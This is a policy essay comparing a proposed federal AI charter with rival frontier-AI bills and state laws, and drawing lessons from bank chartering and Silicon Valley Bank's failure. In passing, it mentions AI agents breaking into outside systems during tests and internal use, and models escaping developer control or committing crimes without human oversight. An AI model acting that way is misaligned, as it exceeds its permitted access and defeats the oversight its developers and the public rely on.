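Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, has made a very similar case for legislation. On 4 October, three days after Jayapal released the framework, she said on television that self-regulation by Big Tech had been "a proven failure". According to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she urged Congress to act as it had on railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. Drug makers need federal permission to sell a drug, and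 nuclear plants need it to run a reactor, so the comparison fits a federal charter. But Khan welcomed "some efforts" in Congress without naming Jayapal's proposal.

Three weeks earlier, Khan had called for officials to enforce existing laws, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since Jayapal would keep those laws. But on 4 October Khan also told viewers to take the FTC's new investigation of AI companies with "a huge grain of salt", because the agency's chair says that President Trump alone decides what it does. A Charter Authority under the same president could have the same problem, and it would also have the power to close companies.

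Common Dreams tagged its story on the framework with the names of Khan and the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against Big Tech, but the tags don't show that either endorsed the framework. Unions would gain a lot from Jayapal's plan, including a board seat and guaranteed recognition. A week before the framework came out, the presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Teamsters endorsed a narrower bill to help workers through the changes AI brings and make the industry pay for it, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

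In April, a broader group had asked for federal AI law centered on workers, in a statement published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions. The signatories included the Service Employees International Union, the Consumer Federation of America and the consumer group Public Citizen. They are natural allies for Jayapal, but their request for worker protections came six months before her framework and does not commit them to a charter.

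### One cause and one law

The weakest step in Jayapal's argument is the inference that harms with a common cause, the profit motive, should be governed by a single law. The profit motive also leads companies to pollute rivers, underpay their staff and sell unsafe cars. Congress deals with those harms through separate laws and agencies, partly because they require different expertise.

If surveillance is the common cause of these harms, a shorter law might be enough, since Congress could restrict surveillance and expect the other harms to shrink. Marwick's priorities in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (2026) include comprehensive privacy legislation, along with stronger regulators and access to data for researchers. By contrast, much of Jayapal's charter deals with particular harms, such as deepfakes and chatbots that encourage eating disorders. She probably wouldn't include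 those bans if she expected the limits on surveillance and market power to be enough.

Congress also doesn't need a charter to act before harm occurs. The AI Civil Rights Act, a narrower bill that Jayapal supports, would require companies to test their algorithms before and after deployment, according to her office's *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025).

A single law would help most where companies can dodge one rule by shifting the harm elsewhere. A company that could no longer train its chatbot on tracking data might design the chatbot to get users to reveal more personal information. A privacy agency might see a company obeying the data rules, while a child-safety agency saw a strangely affectionate product. One authority overseeing the whole company would be more likely to connect the two. But Congress could give a single agency that job without requiring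 a charter or putting the union seats and the data tax in the same bill.

The evidence for Jayapal's claim about lobbyists is mixed. The kind of defeat she has in mind happened in 2024, when the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to make platforms protect children, by 91 votes to 3, but House leaders did not bring it to a vote. In 2025, however, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove intimate images, including AI fakes, posted without the subject's consent. Several large technology companies supported that bill, so its passage may show only that narrow bills pass when the industry accepts them.

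Opponents of the industry have also stayed united on single issues. Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* recounts that in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Marwick reports that ballot measures to curb data centers passed overwhelmingly in November 2026. Blocking a bill or a data center is easier than passing a national law, but neither campaign needed a program covering everything from copyright to union rights.

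Jayapal has tried to hold a broad coalition together before. In the fall of 2021, as chair of the Progressive Caucus, she delayed a House vote on a popular infrastructure bill to keep it tied to Build Back Better, a much larger package on climate, childcare and health. She gave way in November, the infrastructure bill became law, and in December Senator Joe Manchin announced he would not support the larger package. She could fairly argue that progressives lost their leverage when they let the two bills be separated, though Manchin had also objected to the size of the package. The following summer he voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, a smaller bill that kept much of the climate spending but left out childcare.

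## The case for narrower rules, or for no licensing at all

Jayapal's main rivals in Congress want to regulate only the few developers whose models might help someone kill large numbers of people. They would not break up Amazon, and they would let companies choose their own directors. Other opponents would not license AI companies at all. They argue that existing law already covers most of the harm, and that licensing gives too much power to officials and to the companies that can afford a license.

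### What three states already require

California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who report safety risks.

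New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. No state had required that before, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

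None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The penalties are also small. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, puts the states' caps at between $1 million and $3 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day.

### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would turn much of the state approach into national law, and it includes the 50-person test for catastrophic risk and the $500 million revenue threshold.

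The draft would license the inspectors instead of the AI companies. Each large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), these inspectors would audit the developer twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked. They could refer violations to the federal and state attorneys general, and would have to if a catastrophe were imminent.

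The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that private inspectors can adapt faster than a federal agency. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) also proposes raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year so that CAISI could keep up with the inspectors. A developer that broke the rules could face court orders and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. But Zweifel-Keegan points out that no agency could veto a release.

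Trahan defended the narrow scope in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She said catastrophic risks start with the development of the most powerful models, so the burden should fall there and not on the "two-person startup without a legal team". She also thinks Congress can't write a sound law on jobs or taxes until it knows how AI is affecting employment, so the draft would fund research and require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

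This is a good argument for doing less. If the inspectors find that developers are careless, Congress can add stricter rules later, but putting Amazon back together after a mistaken breakup would be very hard. Jayapal would probably reply that people are getting hurt now. The draft would do little for a family like Leila's, though it would not take away their right to sue.

A safety group that shares Trahan's focus on catastrophes complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

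### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's safety rules as the FRONTIER Act. The bill, H.R. 9925, sorts developers into tiers, and Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out what each tier would have to do:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's abilities and risks when it releases the model, and must report serious safety incidents.
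- A large developer, with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, must also publish and follow a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit.
- A very large developer, with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over three years, must also give a licensed inspector continuing access to its records.

In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, says the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and leaves smaller innovators free of red tape. Spending is a better guide to danger than Jayapal's valuation test, for the reasons Ball and Ramakrishnan gave. But because the bill also has a revenue requirement, a laboratory that spent $3 billion on research and sold nothing would be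 exempt from the safety plan and the audit, even if its unreleased model were the most dangerous in the country.

The computing threshold could also become outdated quickly, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise it but not lower it as training becomes more efficient.

Inspectors would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one outweighed by the model's expected benefits. A model that might cure cancers could therefore pass with a higher chance of helping a terrorist than would be allowed for a model that writes advertisements. That may be the right approach, but inspectors would have to compare risks with benefits when nobody has a reliable method for estimating either.

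The developer would also choose the inspector. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities, and an AI inspector could face the same temptation to please its client. To guard against this, the bill would require inspectors to disclose their funding and show their independence from the industry. An inspector could also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the inspector had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

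The biggest change from the June draft is that the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) describes the bill as an advance on the draft that still needs important changes.

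Jayapal's complaint about fines would still apply to the ordinary penalties. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost $365 million. That would hurt a developer that had just reached the top tier, but it is about 0.1% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices. Under the bill, private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the leading developers and their models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

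The draft sets a high threshold for blocking a model. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes it as a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses similar numbers, but it also counts chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

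The two proposals differ even more in procedure. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary stop the model first and defend the order afterward, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge in Washington, DC, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains. A judge would be a useful check on an official with a grudge, but the model would presumably stay in use until the judge ruled.

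Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably makes it harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. That could happen if a new law replaced officials' existing powers, such as those behind the June 2026 order against an Anthropic model. The FRONTIER Act poses some of the same risk, because its emergency order would become the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. After the backlash, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would update the language on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds.

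Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for much more in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

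Amodei's plan goes further than Jayapal's in one respect, by letting officials step in during training. Her federal tests come before a high-risk system is released, but a model can do damage while only its developer is using it. Some of this year's break-ins by AI agents into outside systems happened during tests and internal work. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, and Jayapal could cover it too by requiring approval before a company uses a powerful new model on its own network.

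| Plan | Companies it covers | Inspectors | What the government could stop | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayapal's framework | All AI companies | Federal officials and certified nonprofits | Companies without a charter and high-risk systems without approval | None |
| Great American AI Act draft | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Private bodies with a federal license | No veto over releases | Displaces laws on model development for three years |
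| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for bigger ones | Private auditors, plus licensed inspectors for the biggest | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, by order of the commerce secretary | Displaces state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, by court order | Displaces some laws, including California's SB 53 |

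The plans would differ most when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. Suppose testers find that a new model gives good advice on growing a deadly virus, but they can't tell whether an amateur could follow it. Under Jayapal's framework, the company would have to show that the model was safe, so it would probably have to hold the model back. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent, so the company could probably release it. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would also need to convince a judge. Someone who thinks that one bad release could kill thousands should prefer Jayapal's rule. The rule is harder to defend for a high-risk system that could do nothing worse than wrongly reject a job application, because the applicant can complain and the company can correct the mistake.

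### Whether states should keep their laws

Unlike Jayapal's framework, all three federal bills and drafts in the table would displace some state law, and this preemption has caused more argument than their safety rules.

Supporters of preemption argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't sensibly train a separate version for each state. In his own draft statute, Ball writes that a patchwork of state rules on designing and testing models burdens startups and open-source developers in particular. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reviews a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, another Washington State Democrat. It argues that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the patchwork.

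So far the patchwork of state laws is not very burdensome for the leading developers. The California, New York and Illinois laws are so similar that a company could comply with all three by writing one safety plan, hiring one auditor and reporting every incident within 72 hours. The argument about the patchwork is stronger for the future, since other states could pass conflicting rules.

Trahan accepted preemption only if the federal standard was strong, and told Hendrix that a bill displacing state law without one would be a moratorium. She distinguishes between regulating how a model is developed and regulating how it is used. Under the June draft, California would have lost its law requiring developers to summarize their training data and part of its law on marking AI-generated images, but it could still have regulated AI in hiring, housing, healthcare and credit. The preemption would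 also have expired after three years, so that Congress would have to review the results.

Many of Trahan's usual allies objected to the draft. The AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticized its preemption of state law, while two software and technology trade groups supported the draft. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave it a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act is meant to preempt less. It lists only state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, and expressly protects state laws on how companies use AI and on the safety of minors.

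Some of the suspicion comes from recent federal efforts to limit state AI rules. After the Senate voted down a ten-year ban on such rules in 2025, supporters tried to put a moratorium in the annual defense bill. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Edward Markey urged Democrats to oppose the whole bill if it contained one, according to PYMNTS. That December, President Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, and the effort later stalled in the courts, Broadband Breakfast reports. Neither move came with a federal safety law to replace the state rules.

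Jayapal says that more enforcers make the law stronger, and her charter would leave state rules in place. This avoids a fight over preempting those rules, but it also gives up something she could offer developers. A developer might accept strict federal testing in return for a single set of rules, but under her charter it would face both the testing and fifty sets of state rules.

### Altman's license and its critics

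The more radical objection is to licensing itself. Critics seem to have written little or nothing about Jayapal's framework by name, so the arguments below are about AI licensing in general, and most predate her proposal.

The American debate intensified on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. He wanted to exempt small companies, researchers and open-source projects that fell below that level.

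Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying at the same hearing, preferred rules for risky uses of AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. But four months later, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a framework that included licenses.

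Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that training gets cheaper every year, so people without licenses would soon be able to build powerful models. They said licenses would also concentrate AI in a few companies, and a flaw in one company's model would then affect all the products that depended on it.

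Altman himself had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous". OpenAI was a much larger incumbent by then, so if licenses mainly protect market leaders, he should have liked the idea more. But Washington had also turned against AI regulation, which may have influenced his testimony.

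### Existing law

Fraud, discrimination and the sale of defective products are illegal whether or not a company uses AI. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The agency relied on a general ban on unfair business practices. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and the company later settled.

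Supporters of relying on courts instead of licensing can argue that a court can examine what happened instead of trying to predict harm, as a licensing office must. A court can also punish the company responsible without requiring thousands of harmless companies to file paperwork.

Jayapal replies that these laws work too late, and Garcia's case supports her, since the law reached Character.AI only after the boy had died. Lawsuits are an even weaker protection against a catastrophe. A developer with $10 billion that caused $500 billion of damage could pay for only a fiftieth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. Requiring insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, but no insurer could cover the largest.

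### Licenses and incumbents

A license has fixed costs. A ten-person startup would have to meet the same board, safety officer and certification requirements as Google, which could easily afford them.

Licensing bodies have also kept out competitors deliberately. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to American interstate air travel from 1938 to 1978 and admitted no new major airlines. Established airlines could object to applications, and the board worried about the established airlines' losses. Fares fell after Congress ended the system. Federal bank charters also raise the question of whether licensing keeps out competitors, and opponents can cite the record of new banks since 2008.

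Rules without licenses can discourage entry too. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found that the number of new apps entering Google's store fell by about half after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018. Some of the missing apps may have misused people's data, so the fall may not have been entirely harmful.

Jayapal predicts the opposite effect, writing in The Capitol Forum that admitting only companies that meet her terms would break Big Tech's grip and "allow alternative responsible AI models to emerge". The ownership rules might do that by stopping cloud companies from favoring their own models. But the license works against the breakup. Amazon and Google would probably spin off their AI businesses as separate companies that already had staff, customers and trained models. If those companies got charters first, a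 new competitor would still be waiting for approval. Lower fees and simpler terms for small developers would reduce the problem, as would a deadline for the Charter Authority's decisions.

### Political refusals

Anyone who can refuse a license can use that power to punish critics. In 1972, while The Washington Post was investigating Watergate, President Richard Nixon told aides that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licenses. People with ties to Nixon then joined challenges to the Post's two Florida stations. The Post kept the licenses, but the fight was expensive and the company's share price fell sharply.

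AI companies already have reason to worry about political targeting. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company is challenging the label in court. In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents, and then testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to receive disproportionate government scrutiny, according to Lau and colleagues. That doesn't prove the FTC's investigation is political, since Anthropic had reported real incidents. But under a charter system, the same government could have threatened Anthropic's right to exist.

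Jayapal would probably answer that the charter's terms are public and mandatory, and that the attorneys general who advise the Authority would come from both parties. This is a fair answer for small companies, because a court can overturn an agency's refusal if the reasons are bad. It doesn't work for companies worth $1 billion or more, which would need a charter from Congress. No court can order Congress to vote for a charter, and a senator could hold one up until the company built a data center in the senator's state. Jayapal could fix this by letting the Authority charter every company and giving Congress a limited time to object.

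### China and open models

Supporters of light regulation say that each month an American model spends in a government testing facility gives Chinese developers time to catch up. A two-week review would hardly matter, but a one-year review could let them take the lead. Jayapal might add that a charter would apply to any company doing business in the United States, so a Chinese firm could not sell its chatbot there while American firms waited.

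Open models are a harder problem for Jayapal. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone can download it, change it and run it on their own computers, and nobody can then switch off all the copies. If the framework's emergency shutdown rule covered every model, American companies could not release open ones. Chinese companies, which make the best open models, could still publish theirs from abroad, and American startups and universities might come to depend on them.

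Jayapal could reply that an open model that helps people make weapons is dangerous precisely because nobody can recall it. That justifies strict rules for the most capable open models, but not for small ones that do things like translate recipes, which a workable bill would need to exempt.

### The White House accord and the charge of capture

The Trump administration has chosen to rely on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, two days before Jayapal released her framework, leading companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters's December report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards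 for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

An accord has some advantages over a law. The government reached this one in weeks and can change the standards as soon as they go out of date. The accord also puts no burden on startups. But no company has to sign, and one that breaks its commitments faces no penalty under the accord itself, though the FTC can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception. Jayapal's release lists the case for self-regulation among the arguments that lobbyists use to avoid real rules.

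David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that an industry has gained control of its regulator. In October 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same strategy, saying it was using fear to get rules that would suit it and hurt startups.

Leading companies do have an interest in rules that only they can afford. But Amodei's legislation is for frontier laboratories and would not cover a startup that builds on another company's model. It would most threaten companies trying to join the frontier, which would need billions of dollars for computing before paying an evaluator. The charge of self-interest better fits Anthropic's October draft, which would have preempted state rules that the company now has to obey.

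Capture is also a risk for the accord, because the six companies that must meet its standards joined voluntarily and can leave if they dislike the standards. The industry would be unlikely to welcome Jayapal's charter at first, because it would break up some of the largest companies and put union representatives on the boards of the rest. The charter might be more vulnerable to capture ten years later, when the surviving companies knew the Authority's staff and held charters that newer rivals were still waiting for.

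## What bank charters have and have not achieved

No AI charter is in effect yet, but national bank charters have a long record. For Jayapal's proposal to work, the bank model must control dangerous companies and still leave room for new ones. But some chartered banks have failed badly, and very few new ones have opened for most of the past fifteen years.

### From application to closure

People who want to open a national bank begin with a business plan covering at least the first three years. The OCC's *Comptroller's Licensing Manual* (2021) asks them to forecast customers, competition and earnings, and to explain what they would do if the forecasts were wrong. They also propose an amount of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

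OCC staff then check the competence, honesty and finances of each proposed director and senior manager, and usually interview them. The agency aims to decide within 120 days. A successful applicant gets preliminary approval with written conditions, and has 12 months to raise the capital and 18 months to open. A bank that wants to offer insured deposits also needs the consent of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC inspects the finished bank before it issues the charter.

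For roughly the first three years, the new bank must keep capital worth at least 8% of its assets. It must also get the OCC's agreement before it hires a senior executive, changes its board or departs significantly from its business plan. OCC staff check its progress every quarter.

At a bank's regular full examinations, examiners grade its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether it can pay customers who want their money) and exposure to changes in interest rates and other market prices. They grade each from 1 (best) to 5 and also give the bank an overall grade.

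*Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, describes what happens when examiners find a problem at a bank. They first tell the bank to fix it. If the bank doesn't, regulators can seek a written commitment called a memorandum of understanding, then issue formal orders and fines. Separately, federal law sorts banks into five categories by capital and requires harsher action as a bank's capital falls. When almost none is left, the agency that chartered the bank can close it. The FDIC then usually takes control as receiver, pays depositors up to the insurance limit of $250,000, and sells what it can, often to another bank.

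Jayapal's Charter Authority could copy much of this. It could investigate managers and give a startup preliminary approval so its founders could raise money before hiring a full staff. It could also require companies to ask permission before changing their plans, which would cover a company that got a charter for a writing assistant and then decided to sell agents that control customers' computers. But startups often change their plans, as OpenAI did after beginning as a nonprofit research laboratory with no products.

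### Capital, insurance and receivers

Bank supervision depends heavily on things examiners can count. A bank with $100 million of assets and $8 million of capital can lose $8 million before its depositors are in danger. The OCC generally accepts a risk if the bank can measure it, control it, and easily survive a bad outcome.

AI has no such unit of risk. Testers can count how often a model gives useful answers to questions about making a virus, but they can't work out from that count how likely an attack is. No company could hold enough capital to cover a catastrophe. Capital would work better for smaller harms. A company whose software wrongly rejects tenants could set aside money for their claims, and Jayapal's "AI bonds" could serve this purpose if they turn out to be security against harm.

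In return for supervision, banks also get deposit insurance from the FDIC. People will leave their savings in an insured bank without studying its accounts, so the bank can borrow from them cheaply. Banks fund the insurance through a levy, so when supervisors let a weak bank carry on for too long, healthy banks help pay for its failure. This gives them a reason to want strict supervision of their competitors.

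Jayapal offers AI companies little beyond permission to operate. She wants to keep state rules, so she can't offer companies relief from them, but she could offer cheap time on government computers, which would help startups most.

The receiver is the hardest part of the bank charter system to copy for AI companies. A failed bank's loans are still worth money, so another bank can buy them and take over the customers. From 2008 to 2012, the FDIC handled 465 failed banks either this way or by paying depositors directly.

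If the Authority closed a company for refusing to bargain with a union, a receiver could keep the company's models running for the hospitals and businesses that used them, and then sell them to another chartered company. But if it closed the company because a model was dangerous, the receiver would have nothing safe to sell and customers would have to do without. Officials would know this when they decided whether to act. The OCC sometimes makes a new bank agree in advance on how it would sell or close itself at no cost to the FDIC. Jayapal's proposal could require a similar plan from AI companies, including a substitute model for customers who can't manage without one.

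### Congress and the ten-year renewal

Jayapal's proposal differs from the bank model in who approves the charter. The OCC approves every national bank, however large, including JPMorgan Chase's main bank, which has more than $3 trillion of assets. Under Jayapal's proposal, an AI company worth $1 billion would need a vote of Congress.

National bank charters also don't expire. The first ones lasted 20 years, but Congress made them permanent in 1927. A bank that makes 30-year mortgages would find it hard to borrow if it might have to close in ten years. AI developers sign long contracts for computing power, so charters that expire might make it hard for them to borrow too.

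Regular examinations already provide some of the scrutiny that a renewal would, and they do so sooner. A renewal also shifts the burden of proof from the regulator, which must justify revoking a permanent charter, to the company, which must show why it should get another charter when its current one expires. That is an advantage if the Authority turns out to be timid, though it would come only once a decade.

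### New banks before and after 2010

The number of new banks collapsed after the financial crisis. Americans started more than 130 banks a year on average from 1976 to 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014), by two Federal Reserve economists, tries to measure how much of the fall was due to regulation.

Every bank in the earlier period also needed a federal or state charter, so requiring a charter doesn't by itself keep newcomers out. But several things changed at about the same time. In 2009 the FDIC began requiring new banks to keep to their approved plans for seven years instead of three. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a large set of financial rules. The economy was also weak, and interest rates were close to zero. Low rates hurt new banks in particular because they have no older loans still earning higher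 rates.

Adams and Gramlich used records from about 3,100 counties to estimate how the chance of a new bank opening depended on interest rates, population, income and other local conditions. Their model included a separate adjustment for whatever else had changed from 2010 onward. Without that adjustment, it predicted 34 new banks for 2013, compared with 136 for 2006, before the financial crisis. The weak economy and low interest rates would therefore have caused about 75% of the fall in openings even if the rules had stayed the same.

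Adams and Gramlich concluded that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none of the fall to 93% of it, so the other 25% can't simply be attributed to regulation. When they combined the healthy economy of 2006 with the post-2010 adjustment, their model predicted only nine new banks. Either set of causes could therefore have put off most founders without the other. But the adjustment covers regulation and everything else that changed after the crisis, including people's fear of another one.

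Later figures make low interest rates look less important as a cause of the decline in new banks. By the second half of 2023, the Federal Reserve had raised its main rate to slightly above its 2006 level. Yet according to the OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026), the agency approved national charters for 47 new banks in 2006, two in 2023 and none in 2024. Regulation isn't the only other possible explanation, because by then a technology company could offer accounts through an existing bank instead of starting its own.

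The same table shows that the OCC received 1,236 applications from 1990 to 2008 and approved 1,025, or 83%. From 2011 to 2024, it received 48 and approved 25, or 52%. Approvals fell mostly because far fewer people applied, though the lower approval rate also contributed. Jonathan Gould, who has run the OCC since July 2025, blames his predecessors. In a speech published by the OCC (2025), he said regulators had let applicants know they were unwelcome and would face endless delay. He has an obvious political reason to say so, but the lower approval rate is consistent with his account.

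For AI startups, the terms of the charter and the attitude of the officials would probably matter more than the requirement to have one. A backlog of applications could also keep small companies out by itself. The OCC received 138 applications in its busiest year since 1990. Investors funded about a thousand new American AI companies in 2024, and the Charter Authority would have to deal with all the existing companies as well.

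### Charters in 2025 and 2026

Applications have recovered under Gould. The OCC received 18 in 2025 and another 22 by 5 August 2026, and it approved 21 over the same period. It decided many of them within 120 days, and a full-service national bank opened for the first time in five years, according to an OCC news release (2026).

But few of the newcomers are ordinary banks. More than half of the recent applications involve digital assets such as cryptocurrency (ABA Banking Journal, *OCC's Gould defends charter approvals for crypto activity*, 2026). Many applicants want to become national trust banks, which look after assets for customers but can't take deposits or make traditional loans (Banking Dive, 2025). On 18 September 2026 the OCC conditionally approved three more trust banks, all of which plan to hold digital assets for customers (Lucy, *OCC OKs three digital asset firms for trust bank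 charters*, 2026).

Established banks have objected to the OCC's approvals of cryptocurrency and payments companies. By March, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, was considering a lawsuit over them, according to PYMNTS's *The New FinTech Scorecard Starts With a Bank Charter* (2026). Gould says his job is not "incumbent protection". An AI regulator would likewise need to be willing to approve new companies over the objections of those that already had charters.

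Two recent changes in banking would be worth copying. PYMNTS's *OCC Opens the Black Box on Bank Charter Denials* reports that the OCC now plans to publish its charter denials so that later applicants can see what went wrong. Bank Director's *Applicants Race to Secure National Bank Charters* describes a bipartisan housing bill that directs regulators to test a two-year phase-in of capital requirements for new banks. Jayapal could give AI startups a similar period to appoint their safety officer and fill the required board seats.

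The recovery also shows how much chartering depends on who runs the agency. Gould's OCC works under largely the same chartering law as the OCC that approved no applicants in 2024. In November he promised to keep approving charters and to ease examinations of community banks, according to Newsroom America. A president who disliked strict AI regulation could appoint someone with similar views to the Charter Authority, and companies might then find charters easy to get and inspections easy to pass.

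### Silicon Valley Bank

Strict supervision can do some good. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size that were not among the largest in their own districts. The banks that got more attention made safer loans without growing more slowly.

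The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on 10 March 2023 is the best-known recent evidence of the limits of bank charters. SVB had a California charter, and its main federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve rather than the OCC. But the Federal Reserve's examiners used the same 1-to-5 grades as the OCC and had similar enforcement powers.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology startups, and its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and the managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

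The Federal Reserve published a critical review of its own work that April. When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it handled interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They did not lower any of the bank's ratings between 2017 and August 2022. Staff then spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

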